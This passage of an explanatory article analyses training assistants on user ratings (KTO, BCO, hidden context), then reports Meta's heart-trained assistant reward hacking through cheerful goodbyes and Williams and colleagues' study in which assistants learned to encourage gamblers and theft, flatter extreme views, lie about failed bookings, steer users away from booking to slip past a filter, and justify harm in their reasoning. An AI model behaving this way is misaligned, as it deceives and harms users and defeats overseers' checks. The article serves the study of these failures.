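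Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same gap, but it also magnifies meaningless differences. If two answers are equally good but the reward model's errors put their scores 0.002 apart, rescaling puts them 2 apart. This is most likely to happen on lenient users' prompts, where the real differences are small. Log-odds have the same problem to a lesser degree, since predictions of 98% and 99% are 0.7 units apart. With either fix, the company also has to raise β, because a gap of 1 at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

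### When lenient users see a different style

Differences in standards do bias training when they go together with some feature of the answers. Suppose lenient users all use a company's free app, where the assistant writes 80% of its answers in a warm tone. Strict users all use its professional tool, where the assistant writes 80% of its answers in a plain tone. Both groups ask similar questions and submit equally many ratings. All the answers are ordinary, and nobody cares about tone. A reward model that sees the prompt and the answer, but not the product, will learn these approval rates:

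warm answers: 0.8 × 88.1% + 0.2 × 26.9% = 75.8%

plain answers: 0.2 × 88.1% + 0.8 × 26.9% = 39.1%

With β at 0.1, training on these scores multiplies the odds of a warm answer by 39, although tone makes no difference to any user. A good plain answer would score only 59.1%, so training would also favor ordinary warm answers over good plain ones. The same Simpson's paradox can reverse a comparison of two assistants, but here it changes how the assistant writes to everyone.

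The adjustments that helped before don't help here. Warm and plain answers are responses to the same prompt, so subtracting the prompt's average leaves the gap between them unchanged. The gap is 1.6 units on the log-odds scale, more than the true difference between an ordinary answer and a good one.

The company can remove the bias by telling the reward model which product each rating came from. Within the free app, warm and plain answers both get a thumbs-up 88.1% of the time, so the reward model can learn that tone doesn't matter and that the app's users are lenient. The effect of users' standards on the predicted rating then depends only on the prompt. Alternatively, the company can choose the tone of each answer at random, so that both tones get a thumbs-up 57.5% of the time overall. If it has enough ratings per user, it can also correct the labels for each user's standard before training.

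Pooling ratings from successive versions of an assistant carries a similar risk. If the people who rated the older version were more lenient, the reward model will favour whatever distinguishes that version's answers, such as their length.

### How KTO uses a rating

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and feel losses more strongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues apply this idea to answers. Each rated answer has an implied reward, which measures how much more likely the policy is to write it than the reference model is:

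r = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average implied reward of the policy's own answers. The value of a rated answer is

λ_D × sigmoid(β(r − z₀)) if the rating is a thumbs-up

λ_U × sigmoid(β(z₀ − r)) if the rating is a thumbs-down

The loss is λ minus this value, averaged over the rated answers, where λ is λ_D for approved answers and λ_U for rejected ones. Training therefore tends to raise the probability of approved answers and lower that of rejected ones. The sigmoid shrinks the gradient once an answer is far from the reference point, and a larger β makes this happen sooner.

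Calculating the reference point z₀ exactly requires sampling many new answers, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt and averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs. It uses this average, or zero if the average is negative, as z₀ for every example in the batch.

The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for having more ratings of one kind than the other. With n_D thumbs-up and n_U thumbs-down ratings, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

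1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

For example, with ten thumbs-down ratings for every thumbs-up, λ_U can be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They found this range by experiment and suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better when avoiding bad answers matters most, such as when preventing toxic language.

### The approval rate an answer has to beat

These weights also decide how much approval an answer needs before KTO reinforces it. The following derivation is not from the paper, but it needs only the paper's loss. Suppose a share p of the ratings for some kind of answer are positive, and write s for sigmoid(β(r − z₀)). Since sigmoid(−u) = 1 − sigmoid(u), the average loss on those ratings is

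p × λ_D × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × λ_U × s

Raising s lowers the loss if p × λ_D is greater than (1 − p) × λ_U, and increases it if p × λ_D is smaller. With the reference point fixed, KTO therefore pushes an answer up only if

p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

The reference point affects the size of KTO's updates but not their direction. With equal weights, the default, KTO makes a response more likely if its approval rate is above 50%. If the company balances the weights so that λ_D × n_D equals λ_U × n_U, the cut-off is the overall approval rate instead.

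Balancing the weights solves the problem of users who click mainly when annoyed. In the earlier example, where users were twenty times as likely to rate an answer they disliked, ordinary answers had 6.3% approval and good ones 11.7%. Equal weights would make both kinds of answer less likely, while balanced weights put the cut-off between them.

One cut-off can't suit two groups with different standards. Suppose lenient and strict users submit equal numbers of ratings, half for ordinary answers and half for good ones. The overall approval rate is 65.1%, and so is the balanced cut-off.

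| Who asks the question | Answer | Approval | Push from KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient users | Ordinary | 88.1% | Up |
| Lenient users | Good | 95.3% | Up |
| Strict users | Ordinary | 26.9% | Down |
| Strict users | Good | 50.0% | Down |
| Both, equally often | Ordinary | 57.5% | Down |
| Both, equally often | Good | 72.6% | Up |

When the groups ask different questions, KTO reinforces ordinary answers to lenient users and suppresses good answers to strict ones. When they ask the same questions, it reinforces good answers and suppresses ordinary ones, but the ordinary answers are only slightly below the cut-off. At the upper end of the recommended range, where the weighted thumbs-up ratings count 1.5 times as much in total as the thumbs-down ratings, the cut-off falls to 55.4% and KTO reinforces the ordinary answers too.

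The table somewhat overstates the damage, because the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must add up to 1. On strict users' prompts, KTO pushes ordinary answers down harder than good ones. If the policy could write only these two kinds of answer, and the data contained them in the same proportions as the policy writes them, good answers would at first become more likely relative to ordinary ones for both groups. But a real policy can write many other things, so on strict users' prompts it moves away from everything they have rated and towards unrated answers, which may be worse. On lenient users' prompts, it becomes more likely to give the answers it already tends to give.

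A strict user's standard shifts the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that such a shift leaves the best policy and the predicted outcomes of comparisons unchanged, but it changes the values that KTO assigns if the reference point stays fixed.

A company can fix this by balancing the weights separately for each group or type of prompt. The cut-off becomes 91.7% for lenient users' prompts and 38.4% for strict users', so good answers exceed it in both groups and ordinary ones don't. On lenient users' prompts, a thumbs-down then counts 11 times as much as a thumbs-up.

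### Matching the prompts

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (BCO), propose a correction that works much like separate weights. BCO trains the policy to classify answers as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with the implied reward as the classifier's score. They prove that the classifier's loss is always larger than the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairwise comparisons, so reducing the classifier's loss lowers the upper limit on DPO's loss. But the proof compares approved and rejected answers to the same prompts, and real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may come from quite different prompts.

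The 2024 version of the paper therefore trains a second, simple classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer got a thumbs-up. Thumbs-down ratings get more weight if their prompts resemble ones that usually get a thumbs-up, and less if they resemble ones that rarely do. If the classifier could perfectly distinguish lenient users' prompts from strict users' prompts, this weighting would move the cut-offs to the same 91.7% and 38.4%.

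Jung and colleagues tested the correction on differences between tasks. In one experiment, they arranged the data so that prompts from a particular task appeared mostly with rejected answers, much as strict users' prompts would. On one of the two tasks they tried, KTO made the starting model worse, while BCO with matching still improved it. In another experiment, they took GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers from a public dataset and counted only a top helpfulness score as a thumbs-up. Answers to factual questions rarely got that score, whereas answers in open conversation often did. A small model trained with the plain classifier loss won 12.2% of comparisons against GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. Matching the prompts raised this to 14.8%, and adjusting the reference point as well raised it to 16.2%.

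These gains are modest, and neither experiment varied human raters' standards. The results still support the idea that differences in approval rates between prompts can mislead this kind of training. Matching also can't distinguish strict users from badly served ones, but that matters less here than when a company compares groups, because training only requires knowing which answers to the same prompt are better.

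### What KTO's experiments found

In the 2024 experiments that made KTO popular, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on public comparison data, labelling the preferred answer in each pair desirable and the other undesirable. GPT-4 judged the models' answers. KTO matched or beat DPO across these sizes, although only DPO used the information about which answers were paired. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO.

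They also tested whether KTO was benefiting from the pairs. When they removed 90% of the desirable examples and adjusted the weights to compensate, a 7-billion-parameter model still did better with KTO than with DPO. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO's model won 63% of comparisons against a fixed set of answers and DPO's won 60%, but both figures have margins of error of nearly 4 points.

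These results show that KTO can learn from single labels. But as in the reward-model experiment at Meta, the labels came from forced choices or a common scoring scheme, so the results are little evidence of how differences in raters' standards affect training.

The paper also has a theorem about annotators who disagree. Suppose more than half prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. DPO's best policy can still make B more likely than A if the reference model favoured B strongly enough. KTO with equal weights always raises A's probability relative to B's. This follows from the cut-off, because A is labelled desirable in more than half of its appearances and B in fewer than half.

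KTO's advantage here is smaller than it sounds. DPO also makes A more likely relative to B than it was in the reference model. With a 60–40 split and β at 0.1, DPO raises the odds of A over B 58-fold, so B stays ahead only if the reference model was more than 58 times as likely to produce B as A. The theorem doesn't guarantee that A ends up ahead under KTO either. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority's preference conflicts with many theories of fairness. They also note that KTO largely ignores ratings that clash strongly with what the policy has already learned. This limits the effect of careless clicks, but it could also make KTO ignore a strict expert who rejects an answer that the policy strongly favours.

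### Later methods for unpaired ratings

BCO is an alternative to KTO for training on single ratings. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Jung and colleagues criticise KTO's rule that the reference point can't go below zero. As a policy learns to favour some answers, it has to give others less probability, so the average implied reward of the reference model's answers falls below zero. Keeping the reference point at zero or above counteracts this fall and keeps the policy too close to where it started. BCO uses the midpoint between the average implied reward of approved answers and that of rejected ones, with no lower limit.

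The comparison of BCO, KTO and DPO used a dataset in which annotators had scored answers for helpfulness. Again, one cut-off applied to every answer, with a score of 4 counting as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO beat DPO on all four models, whereas KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones.

With repeated ratings, KTO keeps pushing an answer in one direction, though more and more weakly, whereas BCO stops pushing once the answer's implied reward reaches a particular level. If the reference point is fixed, that level is the log-odds of the answer's approval rate minus the log-odds of the overall approval rate. An answer therefore ends above the reference point only if its approval rate is higher than the overall rate, which is the same cut-off as in balanced KTO. Without matched prompts, BCO has the same difficulty as KTO with lenient and strict users.

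*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to models that refine a whole text at once instead of writing it word by word. Calculating KTO's reference point takes too much computation for these models, so the paper uses the average implied reward of the rated answers in each batch instead. An automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's about 62% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset. This change to the reference point doesn't move the cut-off, because the cut-off depends only on the weights.

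*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) has the model learn the reference point. It adds a dummy answer to each prompt and measures the rewards of real answers against the dummy's. Since the dummy's reward can differ between prompts, it could in principle be higher for strict users' prompts than for lenient users'. However, the method is meant to handle ambiguous labels, and that isn't evidence that it separates users' standards from answer quality.

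*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) combines a small set of comparisons with unpaired answers that it labels automatically. This could help a company whose users rate fewer than 1% of answers. If the comparisons define what counts as a good answer, users' standards don't affect training through them, but errors in the automatic labels still affect it.

A company could also train a separate model for each user, so that each user's ratings are measured only against that user's own standard. If the weights were balanced for a lenient user alone, her cut-off would be 91.7%. But her ratings would accumulate slowly. Someone who gets 100 answers a week and rates 0.6% of them, the rate in Google's coding assistant, submits about 31 ratings a year.

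Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, get around this shortage by using other data. They treat texts that a user wrote in the past as thumbs-up examples and texts by other users as thumbs-down examples. The obvious problem is that other people's texts also contain much that she would like, such as a competent headline. Training against all of it would make the model worse at writing headlines. Their loss subtracts an estimate of this overlap:

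loss = L₊(hers) + max(0, L₋(others') − α × L₋(hers)) / (1 − α)

L₊ is the loss from treating texts as approved, L₋ is the loss from treating them as rejected, and α estimates how much the other users' texts have in common with hers. Ma and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, including KTO and BCO, on five writing tasks. They measured success by how many words the output shared with what the user had written, so the study tests how well the method learns a person's style and doesn't test whether it can learn from her ratings.

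### Complaints in users' replies

Companies can also train on what users write back, such as "perfect, thanks" or "that's still wrong". A strict user complains sooner than a lenient one, so standards affect these labels too. Complaints can far outnumber praise, as they did at Google, and KTO with equal weights would then make most of the answers that users comment on less likely. A classifier that mislabels replies weakens the signal further. If it reverses 20% of the labels, the lenient users' gap between ordinary and good answers shrinks from 7.2 points to 4.3. But a complaint often explains what was wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't. The company can have a model fix the answer and, after checking that the new version is better, train on the two versions as a pair. The user's standard then affects only which answers get rewritten.

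### What comparisons fix and what they don't

Standards cancel in pairwise comparisons, so a reward model can be fitted to users' choices without a cut-off. It learns the same gap of 1 unit between good and ordinary answers from lenient and strict users. In the example with warm and plain answers, users would choose each tone half the time, and the reward model would correctly learn that tone doesn't matter.

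Comparisons don't remove differences in taste. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when judgements depend on information missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what day it is, or which instructions the rater followed. They call this hidden context. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other possible answers.

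Combining ratings from people with different standards can produce a ranking that most users disagree with. Suppose 60% of users like a short answer best, then a long one, then a rambling one. The other 40% like the long answer best, then the rambling one, then the short one. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The long answer beats the short one only 40% of the time but always beats the rambling one, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the long answer first, although most users prefer the short one. That may be a reasonable compromise, since the long answer is nobody's last choice. But the long answer ranks first only because the rambling answer is among the options, which no user would consider relevant to choosing between the other two.

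Some hidden differences between people are harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's departures from the average opinion behave like independent random noise, with the same spread for every answer, comparisons rank answers by their average value to users. Differences in taste are often not independent, because the same people depart from the average in the same direction on many answers.

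The paper's main example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information may determine whether they can afford to go. A comparison records which answer a student preferred but not how much it mattered to her. If 80% of users are high-income, most comparisons favor answers that don't mention the grant, and the assistant learns to leave it out.

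Thumbs can sometimes favor the answer with the grant even when comparisons favor the one without it. Suppose the high-income students are lenient, and the answer without the grant is good for them while the one with it is ordinary. They approve the answer without the grant 95.3% of the time and the one with it 88.1% of the time. For low-income students, the answer with the grant is 2 units above their standard and the one without it is 2 units below, so they approve them 88.1% and 11.9% of the time. Overall, the answer with the grant gets 88.1% approval and the other gets 78.6%. With the usual random error, the answer without the grant would win 58.8% of comparisons.

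Thumbs-up ratings give the right result here only because of the standards these students happen to have. High-income students approve nearly everything, so their mild preference for answers without the grant hardly affects their ratings. If they were strict, they would approve 50.0% of answers without the grant and 26.9% of answers with it. The overall approval rates would then be 42.4% without the grant and 39.1% with it, so the ratings would favour leaving the grant out as well.

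More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of answers from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. But a company can detect disagreement with the reward model they propose, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range is wide where raters seem to disagree.

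They tried this on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, with no labels to show which was which. The answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in the model's scores, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on each kind of judgement separately. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers. A standard reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score 25.1% of the time. Another version of their model, when it scored each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13.4% of the time, but it was 2 points less accurate than the standard model at judging helpfulness. This kind of caution suits conflicts over safety, but it could make matters worse in the Pell Grant example because an answer that divides users would get a low score.

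To find out how tastes are distributed, a company needs to know which judgements came from the same person. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour short answers. This could mean that 60% of users always prefer short answers and the rest always prefer long ones, or that every user picks short answers 60% of the time. A user's choices in two similar comparisons would always agree in the first case and would agree 52% of the time in the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical learning methods can't use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much people differ, but that pairs of judgements by the same person are enough. A company that removes user IDs before training can form such pairs only within a single conversation.

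## How the assistant learns to collect approval

Training on approval makes the policy more likely to write whatever earns a thumbs-up, and some users' approval is easier to gain than others'. In the running example, the chance of a thumbs-up is p = sigmoid(quality − standard). A small increase in quality raises p by about p(1 − p) times that increase, because p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is greatest, at 0.25, for a user who approves half the time.

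| Current quality | Lenient user (standard −2) | Strict user (+1) | Very strict user (+4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.250 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.197 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.197 |

When the assistant's answers are poor, most of the approval it can gain comes from lenient users, since strict users would still reject its answers after a small improvement. A small improvement gains equal approval from the lenient and the strict user at a quality of −0.5, halfway between their standards. At quality 0, it gains almost twice as much from the strict user as from the lenient one, and at quality 3 it gains 16 times as much. At quality 3, the assistant gains the most approval by improving its answers for very strict users.

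This matters when a change helps one group and hurts the other. Suppose an assistant of quality 3 adopts a more cautious and detailed style. Strict users find its answers 0.2 units better, and lenient users find them 1 unit worse. Strict users' approval rises from 88.1% to 90.0%, while lenient users' approval falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%. With equal numbers of ratings from each group, overall approval rises by 0.4 percentage points, so training on approval encourages the new style even though lenient users lose five times as much as strict users gain. Lenient users are easily neglected because they keep clicking thumbs-up even when the answers get worse for them. Training with the log-odds of approval as the reward would discourage the change.

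### Better answers, fitted answers and steered conversations

In the formula, "quality" means quality as the user saw it, so anything that makes an answer look better to her raises p in the same way. An assistant can gain approval by giving better answers, such as code that runs, or by fitting its answers to the person rating them. Some of this fitting helps the user, such as giving short answers to someone who likes them short. Agreeing with her political views or praising a bad business plan may get the same thumbs-up without doing her any good.

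The assistant can also steer the conversation towards moments when people tend to approve. The earlier user, who is lenient when relaxed and strict when in a hurry, approves 57.5% of ordinary answers overall. If the assistant somehow got her to rate only when relaxed, she would approve 88.1% of ordinary answers. Giving her good answers in both moods would raise her approval only to 72.6%.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Steering and flattery are usually reward hacking. A company can't tell from a rising approval rate which of these methods produced it, so it has to read the answers to find out what its assistant has learned.

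### What Meta's assistant learned

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* is the fullest published account of this from a deployed product. Meta chose the heart emoji as its signal partly because hearts correlated with users returning. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who like the assistant may send hearts and return without either causing the other.

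The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on a million messages was fairly good at predicting hearts. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Han and colleagues filtered the training data to fix the problem with refusals, but this helped only slightly.

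Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, combining this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety that came from paid annotators' comparisons. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version. The weight on hearts was 0 in the version they call baseline, 0.1 in moderate and 0.3 in aggressive. At each step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt and was trained on the one with the highest reward. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

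| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users sent more hearts, but the helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model fitted to comparisons produces scores with no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.25 gap between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would choose the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

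The most visible change was that answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People may want warmth in those conversations, and annotators following a guideline could undervalue it, so a lower helpfulness score doesn't prove that users were worse off.

After training, the assistant said goodbye more often, sometimes when it made no sense. People often send a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In one example, a user greeted the assistant and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, the user typed gibberish and the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

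Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one didn't repeat itself like this. But the moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. It had learned the same habit in a form that is harder to notice in individual conversations.

The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% rise. If messages with "bye" kept getting hearts at twice the average rate, increasing their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Other ways of closing a conversation may have added more, but counting "bye" misses them. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone, although Han and colleagues didn't test tone and closings separately.

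Before this experiment, the reward model's average scores had closely tracked the rate of hearts across ten versions of the assistant (a correlation of 0.95), none of them trained directly on hearts. In the two versions that were trained directly on hearts, the scores rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. This would be expected if training had partly exploited the reward model's errors.

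Han and colleagues limited the damage by trying several weights and choosing a low one. They suggest that rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high would work better, but they leave this to future work. Under that rule, a goodbye could earn the reward if the user is leaving, but not if the user has just said hello.

### Silence as disapproval

Meta's labels made goodbyes especially rewarding because they counted silence as a negative. The chance that a message gets a heart is

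P(heart) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user clicks, given that she likes it)

The user's standard affects the first factor, and the second is how readily she clicks. Suppose the lenient user gives a heart to 0.1% of the answers she likes and the strict user to 0.2%.

| User | Ordinary answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: likes the answer | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| Lenient: sends a heart | 0.088% | 0.095% |
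| Strict: likes the answer | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| Strict: sends a heart | 0.054% | 0.100% |

The strict user sends slightly more hearts for good answers, although she likes only half of them. A reward model trained on these labels would predict that good answers please her more than the lenient user. Someone who likes every answer but doesn't know to press and hold a message to bring up the heart would seem to like none of them. If lenient and strict users each read half the good answers, the user would have liked about 73% of the messages labelled 0.

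Ratings with two buttons are less vulnerable than hearts to changes in how readily people click. If something about an answer makes both satisfied and dissatisfied users twice as likely to click, the approval rate stays the same, but the rate of hearts doubles. An assistant trained on hearts can therefore gain as much by making people more likely to click as by improving its answers. With an even mix of lenient and strict users who are equally ready to click, going from ordinary to good answers raises the rate of hearts by 26%. A 26% increase in readiness to click has the same effect.

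Meta raised the share of hearts in its training data to 10%, but this doesn't separate the two factors, because it multiplies the odds of a heart by about the same number for every message. Correcting for how readily each user clicks would remove the difference between the two users in the table, but the same user would still be more likely to click after a goodbye than after another answer. A company could instead train a model to predict whether a reaction was positive or negative, using only messages that got one. Silence would then no longer count as dislike, but the company would have far less data, and users who click mainly when annoyed would still be overrepresented.

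### Training on users who reward harmful answers

Meta's assistant became cheerful and too quick to say goodbye. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback could teach an assistant much worse behaviour. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with prior safety training, in four simulated settings.

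- In therapy-talk, a user describes a problem such as drinking or gambling and wants encouragement to continue.
- In booking-assistance, the assistant tries to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- In action-advice, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the assistant persuades them to, they enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
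- In political-questions, the user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals their own views.

A second language model played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the assistant held 160 conversations. Williams and colleagues treated the ten highest-scoring conversations as thumbs-up examples and the ten lowest-scoring as thumbs-down examples. They trained the assistant on these examples with KTO, then repeated the process with the new version.

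Training on only the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations lets rare behaviour spread quickly. Suppose the assistant encourages a user's gambling in only 1% of conversations, and those conversations always score near the top. They would make up about 16% of the thumbs-up examples. After the next round of training, the assistant would encourage gambling more often, and that share would grow.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In therapy-talk, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked for reassurance about taking medication from work to sell. The trained assistant called her plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. In booking-assistance, it claimed that failed bookings had gone through, acted as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In action-advice, it left out the risks, and in political-questions, it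 agreed even with extreme views.

Williams and colleagues got similar behaviour without KTO, using a simpler method that trains only on the best conversations, although it learned more slowly and less reliably.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-talk experiment so that most users rewarded good advice and only a minority, whom they call gameable, still rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant saw a short profile of each user, and gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their bad habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

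Profiles that call someone gullible make gameable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues also tried subtler cues, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one test, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The assistant learned to treat the two groups differently faster than it had with the "gullible" profiles, perhaps because that word had prompted some caution. In another test, both kinds of user started with identical messages, and the assistant had to tell them apart from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

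The colour test is a more dangerous version of the earlier example with warm and plain answers, where a reward model wrongly treated a harmless style as a cause of approval. In the colour test, the policy can use a harmless fact about users to predict which of them will approve of harm.

A cue that a user is gameable has to be much stronger when such users are rare. Suppose harmful encouragement gains as much reward with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. It then increases expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The profiles in the 2% experiment were probably strong enough for this, but a vague hint in a user's message might not be. The tests with subtler cues don't show whether it would be, because half of their users were gameable.

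### Gameable users are not just lenient

A lenient user still approves good answers more often than bad ones, but a gameable user approves a harmful answer more often than a good one. Suppose honest advice about gambling has a quality of 0, and most users put the quality of encouragement to gamble at −3, while gameable users put it at 3.

| User | Approves honest advice | Approves encouragement |
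|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Strict | 26.9% | 1.8% |
| Gameable, with the lenient standard | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Gameable, with the strict standard | 26.9% | 88.1% |

A low standard gives a gameable user some protection. She already approves most honest advice, so encouragement can raise her chance of approving only a little. If the company uses the chance of approval as its reward, with β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of encouragement over honest advice by about 3 for a lenient gameable user and by about 450 for a strict one.

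A small minority of gameable users has almost no effect on a policy that can't distinguish them from other users. If 2% of users were gameable and 98% were ordinary lenient users, encouragement would get 28% approval and honest advice 88%, so training would suppress encouragement for everyone. Information about the user makes the harm possible, and an assistant with access to past conversations has a lot of that information.

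If a user really does prefer an encouraging answer that harms her, neither correcting ratings for each user's standard nor switching to comparisons helps. Her ratings look like those of someone with unusual tastes, though she may later regret approving the answer. To tell the two cases apart, a company needs information from outside the rating, such as what happened next or someone else's judgement.

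In the booking failures, no user can see that the tool returned an error, so strict and lenient users alike will approve of a confirmation they believe. These failures therefore don't depend on an unusual minority of users. The remedy is to show users what the tool did, or to collect ratings after they have found out whether they have a booking.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix standard safety training data into every round, up to 75% of the total, which reduced harmful behaviour only a little. In therapy-talk, the assistant still encouraged gameable users, but it did better on general tests for flattery and toxic language, so the data made it look safer than it was.

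These tests detected the behaviour poorly even without the extra data. After training with 2% gameable users, the assistant scored about the same as the original model on all of them. The test questions contained no sign that the user was gameable, so they didn't trigger the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, which changed the instructions, used a stricter cut-off, or added the removed conversations back as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

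In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter let many of these conversations through, although its instructions said that hiding a booking error was deception. Users are also less likely to discover this manipulation than a missing reservation.

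The filter failed differently in therapy-talk and political-questions, where it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations but the assistant still learned to produce them. Williams and colleagues found that the assistant could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. If slightly encouraging replies consistently score higher than neutral ones, training can make the assistant more encouraging than any reply left in the data. To prevent this, a company would have to look for such patterns in its ratings as well as remove individual bad examples.

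Asking the assistant to reason in writing before it replied was not a reliable safeguard. The trained model almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, so a reviewer who relied on its reasoning would mostly find kind intentions. The model gave these justifications even though its training hadn't included written reasoning. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

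### Simulated users and small models

The study can be criticized for involving no real people. Language models played the users and scored the replies, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. They acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The assistant was also a small model, and larger models with better safety training might not learn the same behavior.

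Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it is. Given the result for the 2% minority, the simulation only has to describe a few people who sometimes reward bad advice, not most people. A trial with real users would be expensive, and deliberately training an assistant to encourage addiction in real people would be unethical. They also point to a separate study in which training on feedback from paid human judges led models to mislead those judges about whether answers were correct. As for model size, they repeated the training with three Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased substantially in those too.

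The reply is convincing that some people reward bad advice, but less convincing about how much a real assistant would learn from their ratings. In the simulation, every conversation got a detailed score, and training used the conversations with the most extreme scores. Real users rate few answers. If 2% of users are gameable and people rate 0.6% of answers, as at Google, about 12 in every 100,000 answers would carry a gameable user's rating, and most of those answers would concern harmless subjects. A large product might still collect thousands of relevant ratings over time, so their rarity doesn't rule out the effect, but it makes the learning slower and noisier than in the simulation.

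In a follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found more mixed results on model size. They adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking-assistance, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model behaved towards those users than towards the rest.

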